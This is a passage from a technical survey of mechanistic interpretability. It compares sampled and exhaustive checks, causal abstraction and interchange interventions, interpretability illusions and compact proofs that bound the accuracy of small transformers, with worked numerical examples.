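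The researchers estimated each axiom's error rate and gave an upper bound on it. One bound is 0.0000374, which corresponds to no violations in a test set of about 80,000 formulas.

They also applied the axioms to a well-known network that Neel Nanda and colleagues had reverse-engineered in 2023. It adds two numbers a and b between 0 and 112 and returns the remainder after division by 113. According to the proposed algorithm, the network represents each number by the sines and cosines of a few angles. It combines them with identities such as

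cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

where w is a multiple of 2π/113. It then gives every candidate answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right remainder. The algorithm therefore makes a separate, testable claim about each stage of the computation.

### Equality on most inputs or inclusion on all of them

Classical soundness requires each abstract step to cover every result of the corresponding concrete step. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) also uses this definition. In the four axioms, α and γ translate single values instead of sets, and they don't have to form a Galois connection.

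The axioms require more precision than classical abstract interpretation, but they allow some errors. A classical analysis may return "satisfiable or unsatisfiable", but its result must always include the network's actual answer. An algorithm that meets the axioms must usually give exactly the network's answer, but it may be completely wrong on a few inputs.

The axioms also differ from Zhang and Wiklicky's probabilistic abstract interpretation, which follows a distribution through the network. Checking the axioms requires only independent samples and produces a statistical certificate with a stated confidence level.

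### What the samples establish

By the same calculation as in the first section, 300 independent samples without a violation give a one-sided 95 per cent bound of about 1 per cent on an axiom's error rate. With three violations, the bound rises to about 2.6 per cent. The samples must be new, because decision trees usually fit the formulas used to build them better than they fit others.

Each axiom at each step needs its own check, and the chance that at least one of eight separate 95 per cent bounds is wrong could be as high as 40 per cent. To have 95 per cent confidence in all eight at once, with no violations in 300 samples, we must raise each bound on the violation rate from 1 per cent to about 1.7 per cent.

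Even a very low error rate can allow many exceptions. With ten possible literals (five variables and their negations), there are 100 ways to write a two-literal clause and 10²⁰ ways to write a formula of ten clauses. If the test formulas were drawn uniformly from these, an error rate of 0.0000374 would still allow about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ exceptions, and the certificate doesn't identify any of them.

### Small errors at every step

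Suppose component equivalence holds at every step for some input. The algorithm and the network then agree after step 1, so step 2 of the algorithm starts from a value that matches the network's, and the same argument applies to each later step. Prefix equivalence can therefore fail only on an input where at least one component fails. If each component fails on at most a fraction ε of inputs, then by the union bound the prefix of i steps fails on at most a fraction iε of inputs.

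With two steps and ε = 1 per cent, some step fails on at most 2 per cent of inputs. With 100 steps, the bound is 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. This worst case is possible, because each step could fail on a different 1 per cent of inputs. If the failures were independent, at least one step would fail on about 63 per cent of inputs.

Palumbo and colleagues use the union bound and a test with 1 per cent noise to argue for separate prefix checks. The reverse argument, from prefixes to components, is much stronger. If the prefixes of i − 1 and i steps each fail on at most ε of inputs, component i fails on at most 2ε, however long the program is. Prefix checks are therefore better evidence that the whole algorithm works, while component checks show which step is wrong.

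Errors at separate positions in an answer accumulate in a similar way. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, studied transformers designed to be converted automatically into readable Python code. On an addition task, one model predicted 75 per cent of the output tokens correctly but got the complete answer right less than 3 per cent of the time.

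A step can also be slightly wrong on every input instead of badly wrong on a few. For this case, Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, gives a bound that the proof assistant Lean has checked. If block i and its replacement differ by at most εᵢ on every input, and later blocks can stretch differences by factors of at most Lⱼ, the final outputs differ by at most

the sum over i of εᵢ × (the product of Lⱼ for all later blocks j).

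With three blocks, errors of 0.01 and stretching factors of 2, the first error can grow to 0.04 and the second to 0.02, while the third stays at 0.01, so the total is at most 0.07. With 22 blocks, the bound is about 42,000. If no block stretched differences, the bound for 22 blocks would be 0.22.

For real language models, Andric measures the errors on a set of prompts instead of proving them for every input. The certificates record these measurements so that anyone can recompute them, and Andric says explicitly that the certificates are not proofs. The replacement blocks copy the original weights, so the experiments test the certificates more than they simplify the model.

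### When the translation does the work

The algorithm may look simple only because α and γ are complicated, a problem that Palumbo and colleagues discuss in an appendix. For example, to support the false claim that the first block of the 2-SAT network finds the answer and the second only passes it on, we could choose an α that recovers the clauses from the activations and solves the formula itself. The matching γ could turn "satisfiable" into the activations for one fixed satisfiable formula, and "unsatisfiable" into those for a fixed unsatisfiable one.

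If the network answers these two formulas correctly, all four axioms hold on every formula it gets right, even though its first block only parses clauses. The claim passes because α itself solves the problem. Restricting the maps to simple operations would prevent this, but researchers would have to justify the restriction separately.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) likewise treats alignment with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient. Sun and Toneva built transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, using four algorithms that sort the numbers and two that look for duplicates. They made 100 variants of each, all at least 96 per cent accurate.

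Sun and Toneva compared the models' internal representations without a description of any algorithm. Their similarity score averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the two groups, so internal activations can help distinguish algorithms that give nearly the same answers. But the score is an estimate, and a high score doesn't identify the algorithm two models share.

### Checking every input

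When the set of possible inputs is small, an exhaustive check can replace the statistical one. The modular addition network has only 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, so a computer can test every axiom on all of them. If it finds no violations, the result is sound for every input, apart from any differences in rounding between machines.

Lee and colleagues show why this can be worth doing. One of their programs counts how often each value appears in a list. It was right on every list in a sampled test but failed on a list of seven 4s, an input within the lengths and symbols allowed in training. The program counted the 4s correctly, but its final step could only output labels from one to six because no training example had needed the label seven.

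The researchers then tested another model with the same configuration on all 335,922 lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. It failed on 42. A uniform random sample of 1,000 lists would miss all 42 failures about 88 per cent of the time. After they added examples with larger counts and retrained the model from five random seeds, all five versions were right on every list.

This check compares a model with the task, so it doesn't show that an extracted program matches the trained network. Training starts with soft mixtures of operations and gradually sharpens them into single choices. At one checkpoint on the addition task, the soft network got 90.5 per cent of complete answers right, while the program extracted from it got 14.2 per cent.

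Readable code for one step may also explain little about the final answer. Another program had to list the values in [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4] from most to least common, but returned [4, 4, 1] instead of [4, 3, 1]. It correctly counted four 4s, but in the second position that count lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 and the score for 4 by only 1.4, which put 4 ahead of 3. Describing the step as "counts the 4s" would be correct but leave out the cause of the mistake.

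Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proved that a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 matches a short program on all 1,280 prompts in a declared set. The circuit determines whether a quotation should close with a single or double quotation mark. The proof covers only the choice between those two tokens.

Somani also proved that the choice stays the same if every coordinate of the final activations changes by up to 0.01. The final scores are linear in these activations, so such a change can reduce the winning token's lead by at most 0.01 times the sum of the absolute differences between the two tokens' output weights. If the lead on a prompt is larger than that, the choice cannot change. Checking this and the circuit's other properties on every prompt took 67 seconds.

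The proof applies to a modified model. Somani changed its attention and activation functions, removed its normalisation layers and replaced an attention head with a program. Replacing a head can mislead, because the model may recover its performance by learning to bypass the program. A much smaller model did this when Somani installed programs in it and retrained it. To prevent this in the larger model, Somani froze every parameter that could affect the output other than through the program. A circuit for choosing closing brackets was exact only when it kept all 144 attention heads.

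### Steps that return sets

For large input spaces, the axioms could become sound if each step of the algorithm returned a set. The parser might return one list of clauses when the network's activations are clear and several when they aren't. The second step would evaluate every list and return "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable" or both. If each set always contained the network's true value, then whenever the second step returned a single answer, it would be guaranteed to match the network's. The guarantees for each step would combine without a union bound. But if the sets were too large, the second step would nearly always return both answers.

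Ladner and Althoff use set-based calculations of this kind to bound the error of a replacement layer. For the 2-SAT network, Palumbo and colleagues give worst-case bounds on attention that could be used in a similar proof. In a transformer's first layer, each attention score usually depends only on two tokens and their positions, so a computer can check every combination. For example, if the intended position always scores at least 6 and the 40 other positions never score above 0, the intended position receives at least e⁶/(e⁶ + 40), or about 91 per cent, of the attention in every formula. A full proof would also have to bound how much the other 9 per cent affects later layers.

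An exact translation of the network avoids approximation but is hard to read. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) prove that a program in a simple language can exactly reproduce a GPT-2-style transformer with linear normalisation layers. The program needs a variable for each path through the network. With 12 attention heads per layer, the two starting variables become 27 after one layer, 352 after two and 4,577 after three.

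Huang and colleagues make the program readable by pruning it and replacing its learned parts with simple operations. They accept the result if its predictions match the network's on at least 90 per cent of sampled inputs. The theorem covers the large program before this simplification, so only the sampled test supports the short version that people read. The method often found short programs in models that worked on inputs longer than those in training, but it failed on models that didn't.

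Researchers can also prove properties of the short program itself. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) translate programs in a related language into a form that existing verification tools can check. These tools can prove, for example, that two programs accept exactly the same strings, however long the strings are. No tool can answer every such question, but building and verifying a program together took at most 300 seconds for each benchmark.

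Jiang and colleagues learn their programs from examples, not from a network's weights. A proof that one of these programs accepts only balanced brackets covers strings of every length, but a transformer trained on the same examples could still accept an unbalanced string.

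## Is causal abstraction a soundness guarantee?

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple model of a system agrees with a detailed one, both in normal operation and after an intervention. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave an influential definition in 2019, and interpretability researchers use it to state what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The replaceability axioms in the last section test interventions in a similar way.

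The theory uses two maps. The first, τ, turns a state of the network (all its activations) into a state of the algorithm (the values of all its variables). The second, ω, turns an intervention on the network, such as fixing some neurons, into an intervention on the algorithm. In the version that Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use, the match is exact if

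τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. Intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exactness alone doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. A constructive abstraction does, because it assigns each variable its own non-overlapping group of neurons, and τ computes the variable's value from that group alone.

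### Adding three digits

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The proposed algorithm computes S = x + y and then adds z. To test whether some neurons hold S, we run the network on (4, 5, 6) and copy those neurons' activations into a run on (1, 2, 3). This is an interchange intervention, a kind of patching. The same swap in the algorithm sets S to 9 and gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should also return 12 if those neurons hold S.

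The test can distinguish networks that have identical outputs. Suppose one network's two hidden neurons hold x + y and z, while another's hold x and y + z. Both networks return x + y + z for every input. Copying the first neuron gives 12 in the first network, but 4 + 5 = 9 in the second.

Geiger and colleagues require the network and algorithm to agree for all pairs of inputs, and require the same of the neurons that hold z. The 1,000 inputs form a million ordered pairs, so a computer could check every one.

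Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own set of neurons. So distributed alignment search, a method from 2023, uses an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. The method swaps one or more of these coordinates between runs and converts the result back into activations. The map is usually a rotation, and gradient descent adjusts it so that the network's outputs after these swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

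With a rotation, we can find a variable that no single neuron holds. A third network has hidden neurons that hold x, y and z separately, and its output adds all three at once. We can rotate the activations so that one coordinate is proportional to x + y. If we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace that coordinate with its value from (4, 5, 6), the sum of the first two neurons rises from 3 to 9, with 3 added to each. They now hold 4 and 5, the third still holds 3, and the output is 12.

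This works for every pair of inputs, because the output depends only on the total. But the same network also matches an algorithm that starts with x + z and one that starts with y + z. All three matches are exact, so even a complete proof doesn't single out one order of addition, just as it doesn't single out one circuit.

### Exact agreement and average scores

Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, take 100 per cent to mean that the algorithm faithfully explains the network's behaviour under the interventions performed. If those interventions are a sample of the possible ones, the result is at best a statistical certificate, and only if nobody used the same input pairs to fit the alignment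 map.

Scores of 100 per cent are uncommon in practice. Wu and colleagues mention a score of about 85 per cent for Alpaca, a language model, on a simple reasoning task. In the main experiment of Geiger and colleagues' 2021 paper, a network judged logical relations between sentences with 88 per cent accuracy but only partly matched the proposed algorithm.

Papers define the error of an imperfect match in several ways. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, start with the largest distance between the two results over all allowed interventions and inputs. This worst-case distance is a tolerance δ, and the match is exact when δ = 0. If the inputs have probabilities, a second version averages the distance over inputs but still takes the worst intervention. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) also uses the worst intervention, but measures the distance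 between probability distributions.

A third version averages over the ways to carry out the same high-level intervention. Someone could set a room's average temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan won't do that, so Beckers and colleagues give such cases little weight.

The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose the neuron for x + y is correct except that it holds 19 instead of 18 when both digits are 9. The translation τ can still map 19 to "S = 18", but the network's answer is then too high by 1, so the worst-case error is 1. Averaging over inputs alone leaves the error at 1, because setting the neuron to 19 gives the same error whatever z is. But if we also choose the source of each swap at random, only one source in 100 has two 9s, so the average error is 0.01 and the interchange intervention accuracy is 99 per cent.

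τ can also amplify errors. If an algorithm exactly abstracts a simplified network that is within δ of the real one, its error relative to the real network can be as large as kδ, where k is the largest factor by which τ stretches the differences between the two networks. If the approximation comes after the exact abstraction instead, the error stays at δ.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis about which differences between inputs matter to each part of a network. It replaces each part's activation with one from a random input that is equivalent under the hypothesis. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can take activations from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before on average, so a clear drop in performance is evidence against the hypothesis.

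For example, suppose the hypothesis is that the first hidden neuron of a network that adds x, y and z depends only on x + y. On the input (1, 2, 3), we can replace that neuron's activation with its activation on (3, 0, 8), which has the same x + y. If the neuron holds x + y, the output is still 6. If it holds x, its activation changes from 1 to 3 and the output becomes 8, so the test rejects the hypothesis.

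The test can't reject a hypothesis for being too detailed. The hypothesis that the first neuron depends on x and y separately allows swaps only between inputs that share both digits, so it passes even if the neuron holds only their sum. The hypothesis that every part depends on the whole input passes for any network.

Causal scrubbing also misses the faulty neuron that holds 19 instead of 18. Only inputs with two 9s have x + y = 18, so every swap on those inputs replaces 19 with 19. The hypothesis is true, since the neuron depends only on the sum, but causal scrubbing doesn't test how the neuron encodes the sum. An interchange intervention from an input with two 9s would reveal the fault. Causal scrubbing also measures average performance, so improvements on some inputs can hide losses on others.

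### Any algorithm, if the map can be anything

The meaning of a perfect score depends on which alignment maps are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The theorem covers interventions that use values from actual runs, and it has five assumptions:

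1. The inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. From any layer onwards, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable but acknowledge that the second and third sometimes fail. For example, a ReLU layer can map several different inputs to all zeros.

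In the proof, the map itself computes the algorithm's variable. It can do this because, by the second assumption, the activations identify the input. The map puts the variable in its own coordinate and keeps the rest of the information in the other coordinates. After a swap, the map converts the new combination of coordinates back into activations. By the third assumption, it can choose activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer.

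This shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it, so the researchers trained maps of different complexity. In one task, a small network received two pairs of objects and had to answer "true" if both pairs matched or neither did, and "false" otherwise. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. With rotations as the maps, the algorithm's score fell substantially in the third layer. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in networks with random weights, the algorithm scored over 80 per cent with the most complex map.

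They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights on the task of choosing between two names. The models with 31 million and 70 million weights never learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet one map was nearly perfect from the start. The ability to do the task must therefore have come largely from the map. The theorem does not cover these results, because the untrained models violate the fifth assumption. Rotations followed the model's own progress more closely, though they too sometimes scored higher than the model.

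An algorithm that copies the first object scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map, perhaps because the non-linear maps were still too small. The learned map failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues therefore suggest that any such analysis should include generalisation.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but don't conclude that causal abstraction is useless. They distinguish implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it. One of their examples is a circuit for the four-object task that stores whether the first pair matches and also computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It doesn't store whether the second pair matches, but we can work that out by comparing the two stored values. A suitable map therefore makes the circuit an implementation of the algorithm that compares each pair.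 They are willing to call the circuit an implementation, but doubt that the algorithm explains it well.

In their view, a good explanation should predict what happens in new cases. For example, a child who solves the task by comparing each pair should still succeed when the objects are arrows instead of faces. Testing such predictions is a sensible way to choose between maps, and it would count against the maps that failed on new names.

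### Can a rotation mislead?

Restricting the map to rotations avoids the general theorem, but some problems remain. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a network with three hidden neurons that hold x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so the network returns x. The first neuron has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so only the third seems to carry the input to the output.

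Swapping activations along the direction halfway between the first and second neurons, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, changes the neurons to 3, 2 and 1. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if this direction carried x. Makelov and colleagues call this an illusion, because the difference between the two runs in the disconnected first neuron has activated the dormant second one.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the names task. They trained one direction in an MLP layer to represent which name came first. Patching this direction removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, although patching the whole MLP layer slightly increased that preference. When they kept only the part of the direction that affects the output of the next weights, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. Patching a direction in the residual stream removed 140.7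 per cent of the preference, reversing it on average, and still removed 127.5 per cent after the same reduction. They consider the residual stream direction faithful.

Wu and colleagues reply that these are facts about the geometry of activations, not illusions. They argue that the test would reject even the third neuron in the small network, because patching along the part of its direction that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8 instead of 5. But this calculation doesn't rescale that part to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires. With rescaling, the third neuron passes with an output of 5, but so does the supposedly illusory direction. The test therefore can't separate them in this network, though not for the reason Wu and colleagues give. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer can exchange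 the two directions' roles.

Wu and colleagues' stronger objection to the GPT-2 result is that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only about 4 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for the residual stream. By the usual score, the method had found almost nothing in the MLP. The model's preference for the right name can also halve without changing any answers, for example when that name's probability falls from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had argued that partial effects still matter, because several parts of a model often contribute to the same task, and three parts with this effect could together change the answer.

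A later paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), found a related problem with high scores. It tested a made-up grammar rule in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". Using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates, it found a coordinate in a Pythia model with a billion weights that, when swapped, made the verb follow the subject's gender. The map had linked a direction that distinguishes "man" from "woman" to another that switches the verb between singular and plural. The paper proves that such links exist for linear maps under certain conditions, and for rotations under stricter ones.

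The same thing can happen with a more plausible algorithm than the made-up rule. For two-digit addition, a natural variable is whether to carry a one. There is no carry in 18 + 11, so copying its value for this variable into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers' map achieved this much more reliably than rotations did. But when they removed the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. The model therefore seems to make little use of the map's dimensions when it adds, although *Parasite Features* notes that models can sometimes compensate for removed parts.

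These findings show that people can control a model's behavior through a coordinate that the model doesn't normally use to produce that behavior. They don't contradict the definition of causal abstraction, which requires matching results after interventions.

### Comparison with abstract interpretation

Exact causal abstraction makes a claim about every intervention it covers, so a proof of it is a soundness guarantee for those interventions. Causal abstraction differs from abstract interpretation in what has to match and which situations it covers.

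| | Abstract interpretation | Causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Required match | The description includes every real result | The translated result equals the algorithm's |
| What the claim covers | Usually all inputs in a region | All allowed interventions and inputs |
| Maps | γ, and often α | τ for states, ω for interventions |
| How it allows for error | A larger set | A worst-case or average distance |
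| Usual evidence | A proof | A score on sampled swaps |

Causal abstraction has no built-in γ. τ may map many network states to "S = 9", and it doesn't specify which one to use. Interchange interventions avoid this choice by copying activations from a real run of the network.

We can construct a γ from τ. For a set B of algorithm states, let γ(B) be the set of network states that τ translates into members of B. For a set X of network states, let α(X) be the set of their translations under τ. Then α(X) ⊆ B if and only if X ⊆ γ(B), so α and γ form a Galois connection.

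Now let f be one step of the network and p the matching step of the algorithm. Suppose τ(f(h)) = p(τ(h)) for every network state h. If h is in γ(B), then τ(h) is in B, so τ(f(h)) is in p(B). Therefore

f(γ(B)) ⊆ γ(p(B)),

which is the soundness condition for an abstract operation. An algorithm that matches the network exactly at every step is thus a sound abstract interpretation of it. If the match has a worst-case error of δ, the condition still holds once we enlarge p(B) to include everything within δ of it. An average score provides no such δ.

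This argument works only if the equality holds for every state in γ(B), including activations that no input produces. Interchange interventions test only values from actual runs, though they may combine those values in new ways. A proof limited to those values is still sound, but it doesn't cover interventions that set the neurons to arbitrary numbers.

Abstract interpretation can cover interventions too, because an analysis can start at a hidden layer with a description of the patched activations. Hadad and colleagues' patching checks already do this for circuits, and a verifier could handle interchange interventions in much the same way. This would remove the need to sample pairs of inputs, but the same limits on network size would apply.

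*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) unifies many definitions of causal abstraction using category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them. It treats a causal model as a way of answering queries, such as what happens after an intervention. An abstraction is a natural transformation, which here means a family of translations between models. Translating a query and then answering it must give the same result as answering the query and then translating the answer. The soundness condition in abstract interpretation has a similar form but requires inclusion instead of equality.

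## Can an explanation be turned into a proof about the model's accuracy?

An exact causal abstraction is hard to prove for a trained network because it has to hold under every intervention it covers. Gross and colleagues use explanations to try to prove a narrower claim, that a network gives the right answer on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. A better explanation should let them prove a higher share, or the same share with less computation. They call the result a compact proof.

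### The explanation as a hint

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, describe the verifier as a program V that takes a network's weights θ and an explanation π and returns a number. The program must satisfy

V(θ, π) ≤ the true accuracy of the network

for all weights and all explanations. A false explanation can therefore lower the bound but can't make it untrue. The condition also stops an explanation from simply stating that the accuracy is 100 per cent, because a program that accepted this would sometimes return too high a number.

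People prove once that the program meets this condition, and a record of running the program on a particular network completes the proof. This record is much longer than the general proof about the program, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

Two verifiers need no explanation. One always returns a lower bound of zero, which is instant but vacuous. The other runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most compute. A verifier can also run the network on a tenth of the inputs and count the rest as wrong, which proves an accuracy of up to 10 per cent with a tenth of the compute. An explanation is useful only if it lets a verifier prove a higher accuracy than this with the same compute, or the same accuracy with less.

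The program has to assume the worst possible values for the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out, which is a stricter test than patching in zeros or averages. In the earlier example, neurons A and B both copy the input X, and either can set the output to 1, so the circuit containing only A is exact when B is patched with zero. But if the explanation covers only A, the program has to allow for B being 1 when X is 0, so it can certify only the input X = 1 and returns 50 per cent. With an explanation that covers both neurons, it returns 100 per cent.

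### A network that finds the largest number

The main test case is the small transformer from the first section, which reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and returns the largest. It has one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 weights. One group of weights determines how much the last position attends to each number. A second group determines how each number, once attended to, changes the scores of the 64 possible answers. A direct path also connects the last number to the output.

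Gross and colleagues found that the head attends mainly to large numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 40 and 39, then 40 gets about 77 per cent of the attention they share, compared with about 98 per cent if they are 40 and 37. The copying is reliable for numbers above about 6, and smaller numbers are rarely the largest of four. The direct path and the order of the numbers have little effect.

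### Cheaper proofs, looser bounds

Running the network on all 16.8 million sequences takes about 140 trillion operations. The "cubic" proof needs only about 34 million, because it checks combinations of three numbers instead of four. It can do this because the head's output is a weighted average, so a mixture of two smaller numbers can't hurt the prediction more than the worse of them would alone. For example, to certify the sequence 10, 25, 40, 12, the program only has to check simpler sequences made from the largest number (40), the last number (12) and at most one other number (10 or 25). It also assumes the least favourable order. The resulting accuracy bound is somewhat looser because the program counts a sequence as wrong if any of the simpler ones could fail.

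The "sub-cubic" proofs consider only two numbers at a time. They rely on attention falling off quickly below the largest number. When the other numbers are far enough below it, their exact values hardly matter, so the program assumes the worst case for all of them at once. If the second-largest number is too close to the largest, the program counts the sequence as wrong. The required gap is usually between 1 and 5. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the program counts about 7 per cent of sequences as wrong for this reason.

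These proofs also find the worst case for each path separately, which ignores how the paths depend on each other, just as interval arithmetic does for x − x. Suppose one path contributes 10y and another contributes −10y, where y is 0 or 1. The total is always 0, but the separate minimums are 0 and −10, so adding them proves only that the total is at least −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average of one term into the other before taking the minimums. This gives a bound of 0 in the example, and in the real networks it raised the average bound from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent with about the same amount of computation.

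Even more compact versions replace the attention weights or the direct path with a simple approximation and bound the remainder. The table shows averages over 151 networks trained from different random seeds.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, attention approximated | 2²² | 67.5% |
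| Sub-cubic, attention and direct path approximated | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same, without multiplying out the attention weights | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The approximations save almost no computation in networks this small. They are worth studying because the computation needed for the parts they cover grows more slowly as a network gets larger.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, 100 of them sub-cubic. They also applied the strategies to networks that read longer sequences, where running every input is infeasible.

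| Numbers in the sequence | Operations to run every sequence | Operations, cubic proof | Proved accuracy, cubic | Proved accuracy, sub-cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 70.2% |
| 5 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% | 56.1% |

Running the model on every sequence of 20 numbers would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof uses an explanation of the model to cover all of these roughly 10³⁶ sequences in less than two minutes.

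### How small leftovers swamp a bound

Suppose each layer of a network has 100 neurons, and each neuron multiplies the previous layer's 100 values by weights of 0.1 or −0.1 and adds them up. Every value starts with an unexplained error of size 1. If the signs follow no pattern, the errors mostly cancel, and the typical error after each layer is still about 1. In the worst case, the weighted errors all have the same sign, and the error after one layer is 10. Bounding each layer separately gives an error bound of 100 after two layers and 1,000 after three.

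Multiplying out the weights would show how much the errors cancel, but a compact proof has to avoid that much computation. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors and regard it as a key obstacle to compact proofs.

Their own network shows the same effect. Its attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and nearly all the structure in the product is a single pattern, the preference for larger numbers, which is about 620 times as strong as the next one. After the researchers removed the main patterns from each of the four matrices, the remainders looked like random noise. The table shows how much these remainders could change the difference between two attention scores in one network, as calculated by different methods.

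| Method | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all the remainders (exact) | 1.8 |
| Multiply out some of them and bound the rest | 5.7 |
| Multiply together the most that each remainder can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Bound each remainder row by row | 97 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the remainders | 2,732 |

On this scale, raising a number by one adds about 7 to its attention score. The true effect of the remainders is therefore equivalent to changing a number by about 0.25. A bound of 97 is equivalent to a change of about 14, so a proof that uses it has to allow for a number 14 below the largest getting just as much attention. Only about 40 per cent of sequences have a gap that wide between the largest number and the others. When Gross and colleagues used this method for the attention weights alone, they proved an average accuracy of 31.6 per cent.

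A crude bound on the leftovers in the direct path weakened the guarantee even more. It produced the 0.0003 per cent figure mentioned in the first section, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

### A test of rival explanations

Wu and colleagues applied the method to the disagreement from the first section, in which two research groups proposed conflicting mechanisms for the same task. The network takes two rearrangements of five objects and has to return the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so 14,400 pairs. One group held that the network represents rearrangements as matrices and multiplies them, and the other that its neurons respond to sets of related rearrangements called cosets.

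Wu and colleagues found structure that both groups had missed. The weights of each neuron come from a pair of vectors in a small set, and the rearrangements only shuffle the vectors in that set. If a network followed this pattern exactly, the right answer would have the same lead over the next best one for every pair of inputs, so a single run would settle all 14,400 cases. Trained networks follow the pattern only approximately, so the verifier has four steps:

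1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network.
2. Find the smallest lead that the right answer can have in the idealised network.
3. For each pair of inputs, bound how much of that lead the real network could lose.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible loss.

For those pairs the right answer must still win, by the same argument as for a simplification with tolerance δ.

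The researchers trained 100 networks, all perfectly accurate. The new explanation gave an average bound on accuracy of 50.4 per cent, but the bound was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds to run a network on every input pair. A verifier based on the coset explanation gave a bound of zero for all 100 networks.

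Many of the zeros reflected real gaps in the new explanation. Inspection showed that 45 of the networks did not fit it, for example because some of the pairs of vectors were missing. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7 per cent.

Intervention tests had not exposed the weakness of the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated its proponents' interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and got results in the same direction as before. They still caution that a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a verifier involves choices, and some of their worst-case assumptions about cosets may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

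### Networks with an MLP

The transformer that finds the largest number has no MLP, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer that has one, with 512 neurons. This transformer adds two numbers a and b and returns the remainder after division by 59. As with the similar network in the section on algorithms, earlier work had described the MLP's inputs and outputs as sines and cosines, but not how the neurons compute the outputs from the inputs.

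Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral. For each of a few frequencies k, every neuron has its own angle φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve. With evenly spread angles and enough neurons, the sum would approach

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when the candidate answer c is the correct remainder.

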